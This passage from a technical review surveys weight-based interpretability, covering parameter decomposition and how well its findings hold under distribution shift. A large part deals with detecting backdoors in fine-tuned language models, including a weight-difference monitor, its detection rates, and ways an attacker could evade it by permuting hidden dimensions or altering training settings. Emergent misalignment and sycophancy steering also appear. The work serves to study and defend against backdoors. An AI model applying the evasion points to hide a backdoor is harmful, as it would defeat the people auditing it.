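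VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 parts available to it. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each token position. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, counted slightly differently. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. VPD's stable count is good evidence that it doesn't split its parts more finely just because more are available.

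The table shows how well the model predicts text when different parts of it are kept. The last column gives the fraction of its training run that the original model needed to predict text equally well.

| Parts kept | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
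| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model that uses only the 205 parts per position therefore works, but only as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

VPD had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when the researchers trained each method in its usual way. It no longer had a clear advantage when they trained all the methods on the same objective, though it performed better on tests that differed from its training.

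The adversarial results are less encouraging. Braun and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models, which is zero if the predictions are identical. When they used an adversarial search to choose which supposedly unimportant parts to remove, the divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Setting all the matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, so removing a well-chosen combination of these parts can have more than half as large an effect.

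They reply that complete robustness would be too much to ask, because a long enough search can exploit slight interference from unused parts. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals people are likely to make in practice, and admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. This is a reasonable defence against the 320-step result, but it means a part is unimportant only relative to the removals being considered.

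### Mechanisms that span attention heads

VPD can also find mechanisms that no single attention head contains, because its parts can span all the heads in a layer. In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part together make most of the six heads attend to recent tokens. Braun and colleagues multiplied the two parts and found that their effect on attention is strongest at short distances. For this calculation, they took only the sign of the effect from data. When they removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query parts made little difference. A map with whole heads as its nodes would show this one mechanism as several separate heads.

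### A circuit for one pronoun

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit behind this, Braun and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her" when an adversary removes some of the rest. The result has 150 parts, with two main routes:

- From "princess", a signal passes through the first MLP, and attention in the last layer carries it to "lost". It seems to represent femaleness. Removing the last part of this route from the model makes "his" the top prediction.
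- From "lost", a signal passes through MLP parts that respond to verbs and raises the probability of a pronoun.

When they repeated the search without an adversary, they got a circuit of only six parts, which almost exactly match the strongest parts of these two routes. The table gives the probability of "her" for both circuits.

| Treatment of the parts outside the circuit | Six parts | 150 parts |
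|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed in random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in amounts chosen by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand and predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But it makes "her" much more likely than the full model does, because it leaves out parts that would raise the probability of other words. The larger circuit has the same problem when the other parts are completely removed. It also loses some accuracy against an adversary, so Braun and colleagues don't consider it complete either.

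A circuit for closing the bracket in "<u, v>" shows the problem more clearly. Removing its attention-output parts in the second layer from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so those parts matter. Yet when they are missing from the circuit, the probability stays close to 1 if everything outside the circuit is switched off, and falls to 0.021 with an adversary. Braun and colleagues think that much of the published work on finding circuits with masks has this problem. Their criticism would apply, for example, to the masks that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to GPT-2's singular directions.

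### Decomposing only what some inputs use

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that needs less compute and recovers only the parts that matter on chosen inputs. Running the earlier methods on just those inputs doesn't work well. The resulting parts are arbitrary in any direction the inputs never use, so removing the parts has unpredictable effects on other text.

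The targeted version therefore trains on two streams of data, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. Each matrix has a catch-all part, which contains whatever the rank-one parts leave out. The model must run on only a few rank-one parts for the chosen inputs, where the adversary can remove the catch-all part. The adversary can't remove it on ordinary text, so the model can use it there along with the rank-one parts.

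Their main example is CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They decomposed the same four-layer model with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition needed, and found 1,638 parts. When they ran the model with only these parts, its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

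A divergence of 0.6 means that the CSS-only model typically gives a token about 55% of the probability that the original gives it, and a divergence of 2 means about 14%. The CSS-only model has kept much of what the original uses for CSS and lost much of the rest, but it isn't a close copy even on CSS.

Many of the 1,638 parts also matter for other text, so deleting them all would damage more than the model's CSS ability. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for parts that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, and another matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such parts made the model's predictions worse on CSS but did not change its predictions on other languages.

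Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested whether they could rewire a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had memorised both phrases. The targeted method found 248 parts for these phrases. In two places in the network, they swapped the write directions of a numpy part and a pandas part. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed.

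This is a stronger test than removal because the method never trains its parts to survive an exchange. The researchers also tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

Braun and colleagues had less success in an earlier experiment when they edited one part by hand to make every emoticon a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit did.

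### Cost and settings

Rank-one parts have largely solved APD's memory problem. Splitting the four-layer model's 28 million non-embedding weights into 10,000 full-sized parts would take 280 billion numbers, whereas VPD's parts contain at most about 150 million in total. Training still takes a lot of compute because it involves a large predictor and repeated runs of the altered model. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that fully decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Their own method avoids some of this computation for someone studying only a narrow task, but the largest model they used is about the size of GPT-2 small.

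The results also depend on how heavily each loss term is weighted. Bushnaq and colleagues say their results are much less sensitive to β₃, which sets the penalty on importance, than APD's are to k. A poor value of β₃ can still give a wrong decomposition. In the toy model with 50 neurons, setting it too low made several parts important for the same function, and setting it too high broke one mechanism into too many parts. The researchers could see both mistakes because they knew roughly what to expect. The correct decomposition of a language model isn't known, and Braun and colleagues say they aren't confident that their choice of loss terms is optimal.

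### Whether the parts are unique

Two VPD runs on the same language model with different random seeds produced noticeably different parts. When each part was matched with the most similar one in the other run, the average cosine was 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would have a far lower cosine, but a cosine of 0.5 still means an angle of 60 degrees.

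Vigouroux and Sharkey reply that some of these differences are harmless. If a mechanism needs several directions, only the sum of its parts is meaningful, as with singular vectors whose singular values are equal. Comparing groups of parts would remove this kind of disagreement. Other differences are errors, which can occur when training stops too early or when the query and key parts both drift from the original but still match each other. Vigouroux and Sharkey don't measure how much each cause contributes.

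The targeted method gave more consistent results on the numpy and pandas prompts in the four-layer model. Runs with two different seeds found very similar read directions but agreed somewhat less on the write directions of query and key parts. Of the 77 parts found for the two prompts together, 69 closely matched a part found for one of the prompts alone. But two three-token prompts are a much smaller problem than the whole Pile, so these results are weak evidence about full decompositions.

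### Dependence on the data

The choice of inputs affects how finely the method divides the weights. The numpy and pandas prompts use 1,708 parts of the full decomposition, compared with 77 parts of the targeted one. Parts that always occur together in fixed proportions on the chosen inputs can merge into one. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest choosing inputs that distinguish the mechanisms of interest, which requires some idea of what those mechanisms are.

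Redundancy is a more serious problem. If two mechanisms do the same job, either one is enough to reproduce the output, so the penalty on importance favours dropping one. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model in which each of two attention layers could copy a number by itself. Their decomposition missed many of the attention parts.

They then looked for the same problem in the language models. If a part has a hidden backup, removing the part should do little harm in the full model but much more in the extracted circuit, where the backup is missing. They found no sign of this for numpy and pandas, but some preliminary evidence for CSS. The test works for only a small fraction of parts, so it could easily miss other backups. Full decompositions have the same unsolved problem, so anyone who used one to delete a fact from a model might leave a second copy in place.

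## Do weight-based findings survive distribution shift?

Parameter decomposition depends openly on the inputs that researchers choose. SVD, composition scores and graph clustering don't, which is why people hope that their findings will hold up better under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs on which someone developed a method and those it later meets. That hope combines three claims:

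1. **The result does not depend on a sample.** This is true by construction of anything that researchers compute from the weights alone, such as an SVD.
2. **The description stays correct on new inputs.** Labelling a singular vector "fire" amounts to a prediction about text that nobody has tried yet, and only experiments can show whether it is right.
3. **The method catches behaviour that never appears in the test data.** The usual example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. *Weight Oracles* (2026) calls activation-based methods reactive because they can't reveal such a behaviour unless somebody knows which inputs to try.

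The first claim does not imply the second, since a number can be stable and still misleading. Interference weights, for example, stay the same across inputs, just as other weights do. The evidence on the second claim is mixed so far. Merullo and colleagues' inhibition components also controlled behavior on a quite different task, and Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to predict how a classifier would fail on unusual images. But in Gemma, the strongest token links of the feature that responds to "all" were to words that don't activate it.

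### A direction the test data never uses

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2). The matrix has singular values 3 and 2, and its singular directions lie along the axes. Every input in the test data has the form (t, 0), but a rare trigger produces the input (0, 1).

On the test data, every output has the form (3t, 0), so someone who studies activations will find only one direction, however many inputs they collect. The trigger, which doesn't appear in that data, produces the output (0, 2). SVD of the weights shows both directions without any input.

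However, the matrix doesn't show that the second direction belongs to the trigger. If the test data had the form (0, t) and the trigger were (1, 0), the matrix would be the same. The unused direction might also be harmless, or left over from the random initial weights. Comparing the SVD with the test data would show which directions the data doesn't use, but in a language model these could include directions for any language or subject missing from the sample.

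A trigger is also a piece of text, so recovering it from a direction means working backwards through all the earlier layers. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that lets a model report what fine-tuning has changed in it. The adapter reliably identified hidden behaviours, but a version trained to report the three-digit codes that triggered them did badly. One explanation, which the paper calls partly speculation, is that it is easier to work out what a function can output than to find an input that makes it output "yes".

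### Monitoring a fine-tuned model

A monitor that watches all the write directions for unusual values can detect a trigger that nobody has identified in advance. In the example, ordinary outputs have a cosine of 0 with the second write direction and the trigger's output has a cosine of 1, so an alarm for values never seen before would detect it.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply this idea to language models that someone has fine-tuned from a publicly available base model:

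1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, for the attention-output and MLP-output matrices of each layer.
2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the top 20 write directions.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and record the highest and lowest cosine between any token's activation and each direction.
4. Flag any later input that goes outside these ranges, then widen the ranges to include it.

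Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. Five models came from a public benchmark and used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. Another five came from a competition whose organisers poisoned the human feedback used for training. They trained the rest themselves by adjusting all the weights.

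| Models | Triggered prompts flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| All weights, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights, two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights, either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
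| Poisoned feedback, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93 to 100%, but this range excludes the LoRA model, at 67%. They suspect the method did worse on that model because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats. But when they trained a similar model with three made-up trigger words, the method still flagged only 70% of replies, so common triggers probably don't fully explain the lower rate.

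The detection rate also depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their own models on a small dataset of uneven quality, which made the models incoherent. For two of the three kinds of trigger, the method flagged only 56% and 73% of these models' replies. The rates in the table come from models trained on better data, which a real attacker might not use.

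The method may respond to the trigger words rather than the harmful behaviour. For the one-word triggers, it flagged every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoors matured only around step 250.

The false-alarm rate has a theoretical limit. If a new input comes from the same distribution as n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value so far along a particular direction, and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. This limit no longer holds if ordinary traffic changes, so distribution shift can affect the monitor too. The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.4% on exam questions, which the researchers had not used to set the ranges, and reached 1.3% for one model on another collection of chats.

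### What the weights contribute

On the five competition models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their method with two others. BEAT, which treats the model as a black box, caught 0.3 to 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The other measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's, and caught 12 to 97%. It did badly because safety training also changes the activations, so it flagged 39 to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger.

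In a further experiment, the researchers applied SVD to the fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the base model's. They made this version more sensitive, which raised its false-alarm rate to about 10%. It caught every triggered prompt for two of the competition models, but only 6 to 7% for two others. The experiment serves as a control because the monitoring rule was nearly the same and only the directions differed. It shows that the weight difference between the two models contributes a lot to detection, and that the method is unreliable without a base model.

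An attacker who knew about the method could also reorder the model's hidden dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the resulting difference in weights would be suspiciously large.

The method gets its directions from the weights, but it also needs ordinary conversations to set the ranges, and activations from the model as it runs. Its advantage over the usual activation-based methods is that it needs no triggered examples. On one of the competition models, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained only 10.

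Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, the F1 score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because F1 depends on how common positives are, even when the detector is equally accurate on positives and negatives as before. A detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives would have an F1 of 0.70 with 50% positives and 0.04 with 1%.

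The monitor still can't catch a trigger until it appears. Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions to audit three public models before deployment, by running each on a million conversations and reading the ones that went furthest along each direction. The audit correctly suggested that Qwen 2.5 7B uses emojis often. It used them in 25 of 50 replies where they would be appropriate, compared with 3 for Llama. But they acknowledge that such an audit can only find behaviours present in the conversations, so the method doesn't meet the third claim before deployment.

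*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an activation-based method that flags unusual computation when a trigger appears in the prompt. It can sometimes find a backdoor without the trigger, because prompts similar in meaning to the trigger may set off a weaker version of the same response. This doesn't help when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because no other prompts are similar to it.

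### Looking for backdoors without waiting

Other researchers try to find a backdoor in the weights before anyone uses it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses singular vectors from the same matrices as Zhong and Raghunathan, but turns them into lists of tokens. These lists would show what a backdoor makes the model write, but not what triggers it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger. It uses the base model's activations for individual tokens and compares the fine-tune with harmless fine-tunes of the same base model, so it doesn't need poisoned examples.

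A weight-based check can also miss a backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each class of an image model by multiplying the class's direction by the output weights of early layers and counting the unusually large values. For the TrojanNN attack, the scores did not clearly indicate a backdoor.

Some detectors depend on a sample of models rather than a sample of inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes methods that look for a boundary between the weights of clean and poisoned models. *WaXup* (2026) explains that the weights themselves can then shift in distribution, for instance if someone fine-tuned the new model with a different learning rate, number of steps or dataset. An attacker could cause such a shift deliberately by choosing unusual training settings.

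### Editing weights and steering activations

A different kind of experiment asks whether changes to weights carry over to new inputs better than changes to activations. Contrastive weight steering starts with two fine-tuned copies of a model. One learns from answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other from answers that show the opposite. The difference between their weights is

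w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of w to the model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. Whatever the two copies learned in common, such as the format of the answers, largely cancels out.

Activation steering instead adds a fixed direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The researchers who compared the two methods gave both only a narrow set of examples, then tested them on inputs that were quite different:

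- **Sycophancy.** Activation steering was surprisingly weak on unfamiliar datasets. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone.
- **Relying on the user's answer.** The researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user suggested an answer that was always right, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again did more to correct the resulting habit.
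- **Unethical choices.** Activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, though activation steering caused more contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer.
- **Refusing harmful requests.** The researchers trained a model never to refuse maths questions, then gave it harmful requests phrased as maths questions. Weight steering restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same examples did not.

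A simple baseline, mixing examples of refusal into the original training, also generalized surprisingly well on the last test, so weight steering isn't necessarily better than ordinary training.

Weight steering's advantage over activation steering may come partly from how its effect varies with the input. Activation steering adds the same fixed vector for every input, but changing a weight matrix by ΔW changes its output by ΔW·a, where a is the input activation. The weight edit can therefore have a large effect on some inputs and hardly any on others.

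The experiments used simple tasks and concentrated on one kind of activation steering, and the researchers checked for side effects only with multiple-choice questions. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about weight-based findings, because the direction w is learned from examples. An edit can generalize well even if nobody can say which parts of the network it changed.

The researchers also used these directions to look for bad behaviour without having to provoke it. Training a model on narrow harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. They measured the cosine between the change in weights from such training and a direction for "evil" behaviour. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished harmful training runs from harmless ones without any examples of the resulting model misbehaving. This is closer to the third claim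 than Zhong and Raghunathan's audit is, but someone must know what kind of behaviour to look for. The method would probably also miss misbehaviour that arises from a model's reasoning at run time.

### Circuits found on different inputs

Activation-based findings vary with the inputs, but the variation doesn't always matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to predict the target. The paper varied only how often the words appear in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, with three samples of each.

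The circuits were found with ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between attention heads and MLPs. ACDC replaces the activation passing through each connection with one from a prompt without the repetition, and removes the connection if this hardly changes the output.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, only slightly lower than the 0.385 for circuits from two samples of the same band. Nearly all the variation therefore came from repeating the extraction, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

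The differences between bands also had little effect on what the circuits did. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on the condition where they were found. In all models but the smallest, connections shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

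They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Removing parts of these models confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the circuits for the two differed in both structure and function.

Circuits that look different may be different routes through one redundant mechanism, but a circuit can still do worse on new inputs. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer word-frequency bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 72% accurate on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since circuits for rare words have more connections. A circuit extracted only from common words would therefore fail more often on rare ones, even if the full model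 handles both in the same way.

The weights are consistent with the stable part of the result. Heads that attend like induction heads had higher key composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. These scores don't depend on word frequency, but the researchers used the heads' behaviour on inputs to decide which scores to compare.

Word frequency is a fairly mild shift, and changing the structure of a prompt can matter more. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. They also describe ACC++, which traces signals through the model using singular vectors of QK matrices. It found different families of circuits for different sentence templates, even though the singular vectors came from the same weights. When activations determine which singular vectors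 belong to a circuit, the circuit can depend on the prompt.

### The training data of sparse autoencoders

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the amount and kind of data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if its read and write directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of features recovered for two kinds of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B.

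| Training tokens | BatchTopK autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The smallest autoencoders rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the largest, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found a stable set of features. These figures don't show how well two 500-million-token autoencoders would match if they were trained on different text, so 100% may not be a realistic target.

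Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. In 79% of comparisons, a language model could describe the features from the varied samples more accurately, but the varied samples usually made reconstruction worse.

The type of text an autoencoder is trained on can determine whether it finds a particular concept at all. The post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the direction that controls whether a small Qwen chat model refuses a request. Autoencoders trained on web text couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Those trained on chat data did better, and their features were also more useful for steering refusals. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) similarly reports that autoencoders trained on medical text learn more specific and interpretable medical features than general-purpose ones.

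Features that work on one dataset may also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of question. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) offers a reason. A dictionary of features mostly covers the directions that are active in its training data, so it describes the model less faithfully when new inputs activate other directions. The researcher in the earlier two-direction example had the same problem.

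*FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid depending on an outside dataset by training autoencoders on text that the model generates from an empty prompt. That text should reflect the model better than an outside dataset does, but it is still a sample. If the model writes about a topic only after a trigger, the sample would probably never include that topic.

As with circuits, some of the variation may be unimportant. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that features that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them span similar subspaces in every run. The refusal direction may be an exception, because it matters to the model's behaviour.

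### The missing comparison

The weight-steering experiments compare edits to weights with edits to activations under the same distribution shifts. No published experiment appears to make the same comparison for findings, such as which parts form a subnetwork or what a feature responds to. Hod and colleagues compared weight-based and activation-based clusters, but always on images from the same datasets. The closest comparison of feature descriptions is in an appendix by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, who report that adding WeightLens helps make up for a smaller dataset. That experiment used less data of the same kind, so it did not test distribution shift.

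A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose a model, an ability and a familiar set of inputs, and set aside several new sets that differ from it in known ways.
2. Find groups of parts of the same size in four ways: from the weights, from activations on the familiar inputs, from activations on the new inputs, and at random. The group from the new inputs shows how well an activation-based method can do when there is no shift.
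3. Before running anything on the new inputs, write down what removing each group should do.
4. Remove each group and measure the effect on both the familiar and the new inputs.

Pythia-160m would be a convenient first model to test, because Wang used it to study copying, as did Makou and colleagues. Researchers could compare Wang's community of 25 heads with the 25 heads that contribute most to copying common words, then test both groups on rare words, computer code and other languages. Wang picked out that community by its induction heads, so a fair test would use knowledge of which heads these are in both methods or in neither. It would also need several samples for the activation-based group, since Makou and colleagues' circuits varied so much between samples.

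It matters both how much a finding's accuracy drops under distribution shift and how accurate it is afterward. Suppose removing the activation-based group destroys 90% of the ability on familiar inputs and 60% on new ones, while removing the weight-based group destroys 65% and 60%. The weight-based finding is more stable, but only because it was less accurate on familiar inputs, and it is no better on new ones.

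Testing the third claim would require models with hidden backdoors and similar models without them. An independent team could prepare both kinds, vary how it trains the backdoors, and keep the triggers secret. Two groups of researchers, one using weights and the other using activations, would then have to identify the backdoored models before any input contains a trigger.
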